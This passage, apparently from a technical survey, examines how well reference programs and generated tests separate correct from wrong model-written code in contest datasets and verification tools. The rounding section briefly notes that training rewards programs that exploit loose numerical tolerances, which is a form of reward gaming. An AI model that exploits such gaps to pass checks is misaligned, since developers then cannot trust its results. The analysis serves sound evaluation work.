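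These incidental differences are common in large software projects. Yao and colleagues report that an earlier tool, PatchDiff, compared code changes written by AI agents with the reference changes. Reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the changes that behaved differently, and they couldn't judge most of the others. Under a reward that treated every difference as an error, all of the differing changes would have failed.

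TESTJACK instead bases its tests on the task prompt. An AI agent lists the prompt's requirements, looks for ones the candidate may break, and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if the candidate fails it and the reference passes it, which confirms that the expected result is right. A second agent then checks the test against the prompt alone and throws it out if it requires anything the prompt doesn't.

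Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. This result depends on a language model's reading of the prompt, and prompts can be vague. One task required a program to write its output to a destination such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference program also handled file names containing a second colon, but many attempts didn't, and the prompt was unclear about whether they had to. TESTJACK reports such cases as faults in the prompt and doesn't count them against the attempt.

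A full audit by two agents is probably too slow for every candidate in a training run. But once a test exposes one wrong program, running it on all the other candidates for the same task takes little compute. On three of the benchmarks, a version of TESTJACK that audited a random sample and reused the tests in this way found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

### Inputs outside the task

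Two programs can be equivalent on every legal input and still differ on illegal ones. In a contest problem that He and colleagues use as an example, a program receives the lengths of several sticks that cannot form a polygon with any area, and must print the smallest whole-number length of an extra stick that would make one possible. If $L$ is the length of the longest stick and $S$ is the total length of the others, the answer is $L - S + 1$. Suppose the reference prints this value, while the candidate prints the larger of $L - S + 1$ and 1. On legal inputs $L$ is at least $S$, so the two agree. Sticks of length 3, 4 and 5 are an illegal input because they already form a triangle, and for them the reference prints −1 while the candidate prints 1.

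A validator prevents this by discarding the input. He et al. told GPT-4o that whenever a problem says "It's guaranteed that", the validator must check the condition that follows if it can do so quickly. For the sticks, this means checking that $L \geq S$. If there are many sticks, a generator that draws their lengths at random will almost never produce a legal input. A better generator picks the longest stick's length first, then divides a smaller total among the rest.

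Checking whether an input is legal is sometimes as hard as the task itself. In another of their examples, the input is an array of sums calculated from a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the program must recover the ordering. The validator would have to solve the problem to confirm that an array is legal, so it checks only the simpler constraints. The generator compensates by choosing an ordering first and calculating the sums from it.

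### Undefined behaviour and overflow

An input can also be legal for the task but have no defined result in the reference's programming language. Suppose one program finds the midpoint of two integers as `(lo + hi) / 2` and another as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, using whole-number division. In ordinary algebra these are the same. But a signed 32-bit integer holds at most 2,147,483,647, so if `lo` is 2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 2,100,000,000, their sum doesn't fit. The second formula gives 2,050,000,000 in every language below. The first depends on the language:

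| Language, with 32-bit integers where it has them | Result of `(lo + hi) / 2` |
|---|---|
| Python | 2,050,000,000, because its integers grow as needed |
| Java | −97,483,648, because the sum wraps round to a negative number |
| Rust, default debug build | The program stops with an error |
| Rust, default release build | −97,483,648 |
| C | Undefined |

"Undefined" means that the C standard places no requirement on what the program does. In practice the sum often wraps, but a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and rearrange the code based on that assumption. The same C program can therefore give different answers at different optimisation settings. If the reference program overflows on some input, its output for that input can't be used to judge what is correct.

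Compiler developers deal with this by replacing equivalence with *refinement*, which works in one direction only. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the definition for LLVM, the widely used compiler framework. A target program refines a source program if the following holds for every input:

- If the source has immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, the target may do anything.
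- If the source returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined result such as an overflow, the target may return poison or any value, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value and must not have immediate undefined behaviour.

Without undefined behaviour, refinement is the same as ordinary equivalence. Compilers routinely rely on refinement. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to a tool for checking LLVM, notes that when a compiler translates an addition for ARM or x86-64 processors, overflow changes from undefined to wrapping round. The compiler may make this change but not the reverse. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), who built the tool, say that a checker without support for undefined behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

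The sensible rule for a reward is to drop any test on which the reference has undefined behaviour, and to fail a candidate that has undefined behaviour where the reference doesn't. Comparing outputs can miss such a candidate, because it may happen to print the right number with today's compiler. Developers can compile both programs with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report many kinds of undefined behaviour as the program runs.

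### Rounding

Computers round decimal numbers after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. For these numbers, a test for exact equality would reject a program that differs from the reference only in the order of its additions.

Most systems therefore allow a small difference. If $a$ is the candidate's output and $b$ is the reference's, a common test accepts when

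$$|a - b| \leq \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\,|b|.$$

Here atol is an absolute tolerance, which matters most when $b$ is close to zero, and rtol is a relative tolerance, which is scaled by the size of $b$. The numerical library NumPy sets atol to $10^{-8}$ and rtol to $10^{-5}$ by default.

This test can accept wrong programs. If the correct outputs are all around $10^{-9}$, a program that always prints 0 passes, because the absolute tolerance is ten times as large as the answer. If the correct answer is a count of 1,000,000, the relative tolerance allows an error of 10, so a program with an off-by-one mistake also passes. Training will reward any program that exploits these tolerances, which is a particular concern with GPU kernels.

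The same test can also reject correct programs. Suppose the task is to add $10^{16}$, 1 and $-10^{16}$, whose exact sum is 1. A reference that adds from left to right returns 0, because double precision cannot represent $10^{16} + 1$ and rounds it to $10^{16}$. A candidate that cancels the two large numbers first returns 1. The difference is far outside the tolerance, so the system rejects the candidate even though its answer is correct.

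No single pair of tolerances fixes both errors. The developer can reduce both by comparing whole numbers exactly, setting tolerances from the precision the task asks for, and running the reference at higher precision than the candidate. Even then, rounding can affect outputs that aren't decimals. If a program prints "yes" when the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 exceeds 0.6, the two orders of addition give opposite answers, and no tolerance applies to "yes" and "no". The developer has to keep such borderline inputs out of the tests or accept either answer on them. The comparison also needs to handle the special value NaN ("not a number") separately. NaN is by definition not equal to itself, so a program that returns it would otherwise fail against an identical copy.

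### Randomness, time and concurrency

Two programs that each shuffle five cards perfectly will produce the same order only once in 120 runs, on average. Two runs of the reference program would match just as rarely, so running it twice on the same input is an easy way to find tasks like this.

Fixing the random seed helps only if both programs use their random numbers in the same way. If one shuffles from the front of the pack and the other from the back, the same seed will usually give different orders. A checker can confirm that the output contains the right five cards, but not that the shuffle is fair. A well-known faulty shuffle swaps each card in turn with a card picked from the whole pack. With three cards, this has $3^3 = 27$ equally likely outcomes for six possible orders. Since 27 is not a multiple of six, the orders can't all be equally likely, and three of them have probability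 5/27 while the other three have 4/27. Every individual output is still a valid order, so the tester has to compare frequencies to expose the fault, which takes well over a thousand runs to do reliably.

A correct candidate can also fail when the output depends on the current time. Suppose the task is to calculate a person's age from their date of birth. If the system stored the reference's answers last month, a correct program will now fail for anyone who has since had a birthday. Running the reference alongside the candidate avoids this unless the date changes between the two runs. It's simpler to give both programs the same artificial clock.

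Concurrent programs are harder to compare because a wrong one can produce the right output on almost every run. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. The reference uses a lock so that only one thread can change the counter at a time, and it always prints 2. The candidate has no lock. It usually prints 2 as well, but it prints 1 if both threads read the counter before either writes to it. The difference comes from the timing of the threads, so testing more inputs doesn't address the cause. The tester can repeat runs, force unusual timings, or use a race detector, which looks for unprotected access to shared memory even when the output is correct.

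### Files, networks and hidden state

A function's result can depend on what happened before the call. Suppose `next_id()` should return 1, then 2, then 3. A candidate that always returns 1 agrees with the reference on the first call, and if the system restarts both programs before each single-call test, it will agree every time. Testing sequences of calls and comparing every result would expose the difference, but the generator then has to produce sensible sequences, which is usually harder than producing sensible arguments.

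If the programs use files or databases, both must start from identical copies, and the system should compare the files and data they leave behind as well as what they print. If they share a directory, the program that runs second may read a file left by the first. Liang and colleagues list dependencies, credentials, database state and cleanup among the things a test may have to set up.

Testing programs that make network calls usually requires a simulated server. If the server only replays recorded replies, a correct program can fail. For example, if the reference made ten separate requests and the candidate combines them into one, the recording has no reply to the combined request. To avoid this, the simulated server needs to implement the service's actual rules, which can be a substantial program to write.

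Dataset builders often avoid these tasks. He et al. kept only problems in which the program reads from standard input and writes to standard output. They suggest that developers could often rewrite stateful code to take its state as an explicit input and return it as an output. The outputs are then easy to compare, but only after someone has rewritten the code.

### Interactive tasks

In an interactive task, the program's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. Suppose a program must find a hidden number from 1 to 1,000 by asking at most ten questions of the form "is it larger than $m$?" One program starts by asking about 500 and another about 512. Both can always finish within ten questions, but their outputs differ starting with the first line.

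The remedy is an *interactor*, a program that answers the questions, counts them and checks the final guess. The reference is then hardly needed, except to confirm that the interactor works. A good interactor can also adapt, giving whichever answer leaves more numbers possible instead of fixing the number in advance, so that a poor strategy can't succeed by luck.

CodeContests-O leaves out interactive problems, along with tasks that ask for a single function instead of a complete program. The evidence from contest datasets therefore comes largely from tasks where comparing outputs works relatively well.

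### Running time

A simple recursive program for the 50th Fibonacci number makes about 41 billion function calls, while a loop needs about 50 additions. Both compute the same function, but even a proof of this wouldn't make the recursive version fast enough to use.

A time limit catches the slow program only if the inputs are demanding enough, as with the chain-shaped tree in the previous section. Such limits seem to matter more for programs written by models than for those written by people. In He and colleagues' sample, 14.9% of the incorrect human-written programs failed because they ran out of time, about half the share among incorrect programs from the three language models.

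### Proving equivalence

Formal equivalence checking uses mathematical search to cover all inputs, or all inputs up to some limit, instead of testing a sample. Hardware designers use it routinely. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike simulation, it covers every input state of a circuit, but that it still needs a trusted reference design and takes more computation.

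*NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-writing models, checks generated circuits with the open-source tool Yosys. Yosys joins the generated and reference circuits into one, called a *miter*. Both halves receive the same inputs, and the miter outputs 1 if any of their outputs differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, searches for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. For the integer comparison in the previous section, a solver should find a pair of equal integers almost immediately, because it works from the logic of the circuits and doesn't depend on luck.

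Proving that two circuits with memory are equivalent also requires induction, which shows that if the circuits agree up to one clock cycle, they will agree at the next. *NotSoTiny* gives partial credit. Yosys divides each design into logic partitions, and a circuit with two of three partitions right scores better than one with none right, although a circuit with one wrong partition may be useless.

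A failed check doesn't always mean that the circuits differ. In *SpecLoop* (2026), which uses equivalence checking to test written descriptions of circuits, a check can also fail because the tool can't read the original design or because the new one doesn't compile. A reward needs a rule for these cases and for timeouts, because rewarding every unresolved check produces false positives and rewarding none produces false negatives.

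#### Database queries

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to SQL, the standard language for database queries. Benchmarks for models that turn questions into SQL usually run the generated query and a human-written reference query on one test database and compare the rows, so they check agreement on only a single input.

Equivalence of SQL queries is undecidable in general, so SpotIt solves a bounded version. For queries $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and a limit $K$, it tries to establish that

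$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \text{ for every database } D \text{ whose tables have at most } K \text{ rows.}$$

Suppose one query selects every `id` greater than 1 and the other every `id` greater than 2. With $K = 1$, the tool represents the values in the only row as variables, expresses each query's output in terms of them, and adds the condition that the outputs differ. A solver then finds that an `id` of 2 meets this condition, which gives a one-row database that anyone can run both queries on.

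SpotIt runs the queries on each database it finds, because its model of SQL is not exact. Between 93% and 96% of those databases made the queries return different results, depending on which system had written the queries, and SpotIt discarded the rest.

Klopfenstein and colleagues took ten systems' answers to 1,533 questions from the BIRD benchmark and rechecked every query that had passed the official test, using databases with at most five rows per table. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, according to their results table (their introduction gives a slightly higher range). The top-ranked system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8% and came third. For every system, finding a database on which a query and its reference gave different results took less than four seconds on average.

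One question asked how many male patients met certain conditions. The reference counted examinations, while the generated query counted distinct patients. Both returned 2 on the official database, but their results would differ if a patient had two matching examinations. The question arguably allows either reading, so this difference doesn't prove the generated query wrong. In many other cases, the reference itself was wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how often running the two queries failed to reveal a difference between them, not how often a wrong answer passed.

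The true number of missed differences may be higher, because SpotIt treats a query as equivalent if the check times out or the query uses features it can't handle. It could handle about 94% to 97% of the queries on BIRD, but on the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark this fell to 51% for one model and 61% for another. SpotIt also limits the number of rows it checks, so it can miss differences that only appear in larger tables. For example, a query that returns a whole table and one that returns only its first five rows give the same result on every table of up to five rows, but differ once a table has six. Raising the limit beyond three rows found few new differences, so most seem to show up on tiny databases.

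#### Compiler code

Lopes and colleagues built Alive2, which checks whether LLVM's optimised code refines the original. It is fully automatic and needs no test inputs. Running it over LLVM's own unit tests exposed 47 new bugs, even though developers had used those tests for years.

To limit computation, Alive2 caps its time and memory and checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it misses differences that first appear on a later repetition. It also has to fix the size of each integer, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit numbers. Liao and colleagues tested it on 30 valid changes to code without loops, at fixed integer sizes. It confirmed 20 and timed out on the other ten.

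Their own system, Trivet, has a language model write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step, so a mistake by the model can waste time but can't produce a false proof. Trivet confirmed all 74 valid changes in their collection and disproved 73 of the 74 invalid ones, including changes to a restricted class of loops and changes meant to hold for every integer size. But these are small pieces of code in a language with an exact mathematical definition, and most Python programs, which use libraries and external files, are very different.

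Formal checks have also started to appear in training. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites LLM-VeriOpt, which uses verification to guide reinforcement learning for compiler optimisation. Compiler code suits this unusually well because the reference is the program before the change, and refinement already defines which differences are allowed.

A solver can make the problem of incidental choices worse. Random inputs may never reveal that two programs handle an odd case differently, but a solver searches for any difference and will report that one as readily as a serious bug. Klopfenstein and colleagues had to exclude databases on which one query returned nothing and the other returned NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. Anyone who uses such a search as a reward will need similar exceptions, and someone will have to decide which differences matter for each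 task.

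## How well reference-derived tests separate right from wrong contest programs

Sites such as Codeforces hold programming contests and judge each submission with tests that they mostly keep private. But contestants' accepted solutions are often public, so anyone building training data can invent inputs and run an accepted solution on them to get the expected outputs. He and colleagues found at least one accepted solution for 68% of the problems they collected from 13 contest sites. A training system could instead submit the model's programs to the sites for judging, but He and colleagues found this far too slow. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *CodeHacker* that automated submissions also degrade the service for human contestants.

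The sites' verdicts are still useful for measuring how many wrong programs a set of generated tests lets through. They come from tests that the dataset builder usually never saw, so they can stand in for the ground truth.

### From mutated inputs to generator programs

DeepMind released the CodeContests dataset in 2022 along with AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. DeepMind added to the available tests by *mutation*, which alters or recombines existing inputs. Mutation is fully automatic but ignores what an input means. Suppose a task's input must be a tree, and an existing test joins node 1 to node 2 and node 2 to node 3. Changing that 3 to a 1 joins nodes 1 and 2 twice and leaves node 3 unconnected. A correct program may then crash or print anything.

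*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests with a separate validator for each problem. Only about 0.79 million of them, or 67.1%, obeyed the constraints. A language model wrote the validators, so the figure depends on their accuracy. But Shi and colleagues found a similar rate, 71.4%, on a sample of 2,000 problems with validators they had tested more heavily.

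Mutation also often fails to produce the large, specially shaped inputs that expose slow programs. He et al. report that 46% of the programs that passed CodeContests' tests gave correct outputs but were too slow for human-written tests.

In TACO, a 2023 dataset of about 26,000 problems, a language model writes the test inputs directly. It can read the constraints, but it can't write out a graph with a million nodes, so its tests stay small.

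In more recent datasets, the model writes a generator program instead, since a few lines of code can produce a million-node graph. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, combined such generators with a check that accepted submissions agree on the output. HardTests and CodeContests+ are more elaborate versions of the same idea.

### How HardTests builds its tests

Suppose a task gives a graph and asks whether its nodes can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins nodes of different colours. The program prints "YES" or "NO". HardTests would build its tests from the kinds of input described earlier, roughly as follows.

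1. GPT-4o writes a validator, which might check that every node number is in range and that the stated number of edges matches the list. The later prompts include this validator and an accepted solution, because He and colleagues found that GPT-4o then writes legal inputs more often.
2. GPT-4o writes ten small graphs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
3. GPT-4o writes one generator for "YES" graphs and another for "NO" graphs, and the system runs each ten times. A random graph with many edges is almost always a "NO", so a single random generator would hardly test the other answer.
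4. GPT-4o describes flawed programs and the inputs that would break them. One program might explore the graph only from node 1 and miss a separate part of it. Another might make one nested function call per node and run out of memory on a long path. For each such situation GPT-4o writes a generator, and the system runs it ten times.
5. The validator discards illegal inputs. With three situations in step 4, at most 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 inputs remain.
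6. The system runs up to eight accepted human solutions on every remaining input, starting with those from the more reliable sources, and builds the tests from outputs on which they agree.

GPT-4o cost about $0.23 per problem, and the finished dataset has 26,600 problems.

### Agreement among reference programs

The last step is *consensus filtering*, which keeps an expected output only when several reference programs agree on it. Ma et al., who built tests for problems that had none, run several reference solutions on each input and keep the input only if a large fraction of them give the same output. He et al. compare whole programs instead. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, they trust the pair and use the outputs the two agree on as the expected outputs.

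When references disagree on an input, the input may be illegal, the task may have several right answers, or one of the references may be wrong. Ma and colleagues note that the inputs they discard often point to the last two causes. The filter can also catch illegal inputs without using the constraints, which is useful when the written validator omits one.

Requiring accepted solutions to agree unanimously tends to discard difficult inputs. If each of eight accepted solutions has an independent 5% chance of failing on an extreme but legal input, all eight agree only 66% of the time, so the rule discards about a third of such inputs. Those may well be the inputs that would also have exposed a wrong candidate. A looser rule keeps more of them but lets in more wrong outputs.

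Consensus also can't detect a mistake that the references share. Eight solutions make 28 pairs, and any pair in which one solution was copied from the other will agree even where both are wrong. Davis and Weyuker's remedy was to use a separate team of authors, but a dataset builder who downloads accepted solutions can't control who wrote them.

### Generators that run again with a new seed

Wang and colleagues removed about 1,900 unsuitable problems from CodeContests and used two language-model agents to replace all the tests for the rest. The generator agent lists the problem's constraints and mistakes that contestants might make, then writes a generator program and about 20 commands for running it. One command might produce a small random graph and another a path of 100,000 nodes. The validator agent independently writes a validator, which reports which constraint a failing input broke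 and where. The generator agent keeps revising its program until every input passes.

The validator agent makes mistakes too. To catch a validator that is too strict, the system runs it on the example inputs in the problem statement, which are legal by definition, and sends any error back for repair. Wang and colleagues say they have no automatic way to catch a validator that overlooks a constraint. They report that 100% of their tests are valid, but this means only that the tests passed validators from the same system. 99.66% passed the more heavily tested validators of Shi and colleagues.

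The dataset comes in both forms described earlier, stored tests and fresh inputs. The generator takes its random seed from a hash of the command, so the same command gives the same input on any machine. Adding a meaningless label to the end of the command changes the seed and therefore the input. For stored tests, Wang and colleagues ran every command once, twice and so on up to five times.

One run per command gives 25 tests per problem on average, and five runs give 98, fewer than the 125 they would give if every run produced a new input. Presumably some commands produce the same input whatever the seed, and these probably include many of the special cases the agent thought of in advance. For those cases, rerunning the commands is no better than using a stored list of inputs.

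### Programs from models, with official verdicts

He and colleagues evaluated three sets of generated tests on 1,253 problems, 600 from Codeforces and 653 from AtCoder. They had three language models write ten programs for each problem. To get verdicts on these programs, they submitted the Codeforces ones to the site and ran AtCoder's official tests, which are available, on the others. They also took ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems, with their original verdicts. They compared all these verdicts with the results from the generated tests.

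| Author of the programs | CodeContests (precision / recall) | TACO (precision / recall) | HardTests (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6% / 86.0% | 61.0% / 79.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.8% / 89.6% | 70.2% / 78.9% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% / 89.0% | 87.8% / 75.4% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human contestants | 77.9% / 86.3% | 81.5% / 80.8% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

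The averages give equal weight to four levels of difficulty, which obscures a large spread. On the hardest level, with programs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, precision was 55.88% for HardTests, 17.83% for TACO and 10.81% for CodeContests. For every ten correct programs accepted, HardTests also accepted about eight wrong ones, TACO about 46 and CodeContests more than 80. A model trained on the hardest problems with the TACO or CodeContests tests would learn mostly from wrong programs.

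These figures probably rest on very few correct programs from the 7B model, because the recall values on this level are all round numbers (exactly 90% for TACO, 95% for HardTests and 100% for CodeContests). The comparison on GPT-4o's programs is likely to be more reliable, and there precision on the hardest level was 82.4% for HardTests, 63.3% for TACO and 57.7% for CodeContests. Precision differs between the two models partly because GPT-4o writes more correct programs, which raises it.

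Precision depends heavily on the type of input. With only the ten inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, precision for the 7B model on the hardest level was 8.0%. Adding the random and answer-by-answer generators raised it to 47.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs raised it to 55.9%. The aimed inputs had their largest effect on the second-easiest level, where they raised precision from 53.2% to 95.0%. That level accounts for over 70% of the average gain reported earlier for this model. Precision for GPT-4o's programs barely changed there, so the improvement may come from a few problems on which the 7B model repeatedly made the same mistake.

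With human submissions, HardTests loses its lead in precision. For every 100 correct human programs, it accepts about 93 of them, along with roughly 25 wrong programs, while TACO accepts about 81 correct and 18 wrong. Either could be the better reward, depending on whether rejecting correct programs or accepting wrong ones does more harm in training. He and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to fewer wrong human programs failing because they are slow, since HardTests' large inputs are best at catching slow programs.

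The comparison with CodeContests has another weakness. That dataset has very few AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues rebuilt its mutation method from the published description. The "CodeContests" figures for about half the problems therefore come from the rebuilt method.

### Millions of human submissions

CodeContests also contains tens of millions of contestants' submissions marked correct or incorrect. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for every problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. This gave 1.72 million submissions. Judging them took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

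Wang and colleagues published the results as histograms over problems instead of averages. For more than 4,000 problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Because these tests rejected nearly everything, the problems were useless for training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to illegal inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. It was much rarer with the new tests. Nearly twice as many problems had both a true positive rate and a true negative rate of at least 90%, and even the 25-test version gave over 80% more such problems than the original, with a quarter as many tests.

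The averages come from CodeContests-O, in which Cai and colleagues judged about 11 million submissions with several sets of tests. The last column below is calculated from their rates, assuming that one program in ten is correct.

| Tests | True positive rate | True negative rate | Precision if 10% of programs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 34% |
| CodeContests+, one run per command | 85.7% | 86.0% | 41% |
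| CodeContests+, five runs per command | 83.8% | 89.4% | 47% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 41% |
| CodeContests-O, first draft | 86.0% | 89.4% | 47% |
| CodeContests-O, after three revisions | 89.4% | 90.9% | 52% |

Even with a true negative rate of about 90%, around half of the programs rewarded on hard tasks are wrong. The real share may well be higher, because these rates are averages over easy and hard problems.

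Running each CodeContests+ command five times instead of once rejected more wrong programs, but it also rejected more correct ones. Each additional test gives a correct program another chance to fail because of an illegal input or a tight time limit. If each test failed a correct program with an independent probability of 0.2%, going from 25 tests to 98 would cut the true positive rate from 95% to 82%. The rate actually fell by less than two percentage points, so most of the mistaken failures must come from the same programs failing repeatedly.

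#### Revising the tests against known solutions

Cai and colleagues got their higher figures partly through the revisions mentioned in the previous section. In each round, GPT-5 is given the known solutions that the tests misjudged, along with any errors from the generator or the reference. It then edits the faulty parts of the generator and replaces commands that contribute little. The process stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct solutions and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three revisions. The average true positive rate ended well below 95%, so some problems must have used all three revisions without meeting both targets. The final test sets have only about 40 tests per problem.

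Cai and colleagues do not describe holding out any solutions, and they appear to have used the same pool to guide the revisions and compute the final score. A generator revised to catch particular wrong programs will catch them again when it is scored on them. The first draft does not have this problem, because GPT-5 wrote it before seeing any results, and it already matched or beat every version of CodeContests+ on both rates. The revisions added another 3.3 points to the true positive rate and 1.5 to the true negative rate, and only these gains are in doubt.

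#### Conflicting figures for the same tests

The published rates are hard to reconcile. If the tests for more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct submissions, the true positive rate averaged over problems can't exceed about 65%, yet Cai and colleagues report 85.2% for the same dataset. They discarded solutions labeled correct that failed the public examples, and they may also have used checkers or averaged over submissions instead of problems. Any of these would raise the figure.

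Measurements of HardTests' true positive rate vary widely. It is 68.1% in the table above, but He and colleagues measured 93.0% on human submissions. Shi and colleagues measured 98.3% on problems with a single right answer and 86.6% on those that need a checker, after deleting all illegal inputs, which were 2.7% of the HardTests total. Even that small share can matter, because one bad test is enough to reject a correct program. If illegal inputs were spread at random and each problem had 40 tests, about two-thirds of the problems would contain at least one.

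Illegal inputs can't fully explain the gap, because He and colleagues got their 93.0% without the extra filtering. Different compilers, time limits, checkers or samples of problems could all contribute. Measurements of the same tests differ by 25 to 30 points, much more than most rival datasets differ from each other, so small differences in the rankings deserve little weight.

### Inputs that target a particular program

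All the tests so far are created before anyone sees the program they will be used on. Contestants on Codeforces can do better by "hacking", which means reading a rival's accepted program and finding an input that breaks it. CodeHacker automates this. A hack counts only if the input is legal, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

Shi and colleagues first made the judging tools more reliable by having an agent look for their mistakes. The agent gave the validator illegal inputs that it should reject and unusual but legal ones, such as a list of length one, that it should accept. It also gave the checker wrong answers that looked right and right answers that looked unusual. Each mistake led to a repair, and human experts stepped in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on very hard problems.

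The agent then studies the target program. It can run the program on small inputs to test a suspected weakness and calculate whether an intermediate value would overflow. It writes a generator that produces a full-size input to exploit the weakness. One component targets programs that compare long strings by *hashing*, which reduces each string to a number and treats strings with the same number as equal. The component constructs two different strings with the same number, which random inputs would practically never contain. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used hashing in this way, but the attack broke all of them.

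With DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model, the agent found inputs that broke 64.8% of the wrong submissions that had passed the CodeContests+ tests. The same model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off broke 23.8%. Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ raised the true negative rate from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with one right answer, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems that need a checker. The enlarged tests caught about three-quarters of the wrong submissions that had previously passed, while the true positive rate fell by roughly 0.2 points.

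Much of this gain is built in, because the inputs were written to break submissions in the same collection used to compute the score, and Shi and colleagues describe no held-out set. Programs that language models wrote for the benchmark are better evidence. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% under the original tests to 81.6% under the new ones, and Qwen3-32B's, without reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. Across five model settings, between 2% and 7% of the programs that passed the old tests failed the new ones. So the new tests seem to catch mistakes in programs they were not designed to break, but the effect is much smaller than the jump to 96% suggests.

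In the same experiments, removing illegal inputs from CodeContests+ slightly lowered the true negative rate on problems that need a checker, from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had been failing only because of inputs that no program should have received. Illegal inputs can therefore make a set of tests look stricter than it is.

Ma and colleagues held out 500 program pairs while training the search system described earlier, and its success on those pairs rose steadily. Training mattered more than model size. On LiveCodeBench, picking at random from a larger Qwen model's attempts gave a correct program 74.7% of the time. Using 64 test inputs found by the same model, untrained for this search, raised this to 79.5%, and using inputs from a trained model about one-eighth the size raised it to 82.4%. These rates measure how often a correct program was chosen from several, so they don't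 show how often a single wrong program would pass.

Like the TESTJACK audits in the previous section, a new search for every candidate is probably too slow for a training run. Reusing successful hacks on later candidates is much faster, but it means relying on fixed tests again.

### Inputs with a proof of validity

A validator checks inputs one at a time, and both the validator and the generator may contain bugs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this risk with formal proof. The benchmark has 1,006 contest problems in Rust, each with a *precondition*, a logical statement of which inputs are legal. For a search in a sorted list, the precondition limits the list's length and the size of its values, and requires that no value is larger than the next.

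A language model writes the generator and a proof that every input the generator can produce satisfies the precondition. Verus, a proof checker for Rust programs, then accepts or rejects the proof. This is especially helpful for tasks like the hidden ordering in the previous section, because the generator can keep the ordering as evidence that the input is legal.

The expected outputs come from a reference program that the contest site accepted and that has a machine-checked proof. Each problem has 246 tests on average, which together run 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs. That is a good sign, but a wrong candidate can still fail on an input that the reference handles without special code. For example, if the candidate overflows when adding two large numbers and the reference uses a wider type, the tests may run every line of the reference without triggering the overflow.

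A proof that an input satisfies the precondition is useful only if the precondition is correct. At least two experts reviewed each precondition, and they found 14 that needed correcting. They disagreed about 13 preconditions, all of which were wrong. Errors that all the reviewers missed would not appear in these counts.

Xie and colleagues don't compare their tests with official verdicts on wrong programs. They did make flawed versions of the reference programs, but to collect wrong outputs. They dropped any version written by the language model that passed all the tests. Some of the dropped versions may have contained only harmless changes, and others may have had bugs that the tests missed, so they give no estimate of how often a wrong program passes.

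The method also currently applies to a narrow range of tasks. The researchers screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mainly because Verus didn't support a feature or data structure that the solution needed. They tried and failed to write proofs for another 354. The remaining problems are easier on average than the original set.

### The verdicts behind the labels

Every precision and recall figure above depends on the contest site's verdicts being correct, but official tests also have errors. Wang and colleagues mention that the organisers of the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main university competition, had prepared an incorrect test for one problem. More often, official tests probably miss a bug.

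When a site has accepted wrong programs, trusting its verdicts makes very good tests look worse than they are. Suppose a site accepted 1,000 submissions, 20 of which are wrong. A perfect set of tests would reject those 20, and a researcher who trusted the site would record a true positive rate of 98%. A weaker set that accepted all 1,000 would score 100%. Shi and colleagues attribute their tests' slightly lower true positive rate to corrections of this kind and treat it as an improvement. They may be right, but to confirm it, experts would have to inspect the submissions that the site accepted and the tests rejected. The experts in their study inspected 600 of the attack inputs. All were legal and broke their intended targets, but the site had already rejected those targets.

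Bugs that the official tests miss can also make the generated tests look more accurate than they are. A wrong program that passes both sets of tests counts as a correct acceptance. This is fairly likely to happen, because the reference solutions were themselves chosen for passing the official tests. They may contain the same undetected bug, in which case the generated tests will require it.

The two largest studies, with 1.72 million and 11 million submissions, used only programs written by people. He and colleagues found that who wrote the programs can change which tests look best. HardTests' precision was 18 points higher than TACO's on programs from the 7B model, 11 points higher on those from the 14B model and 5 points higher on those from GPT-4o, but 2 points lower on human submissions. Part of this difference may arise because the human comparison used a different set of problems. Still,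 a true negative rate measured on contestants' mistakes is at best a rough guide to how often the same tests will reject a model's wrong programs.

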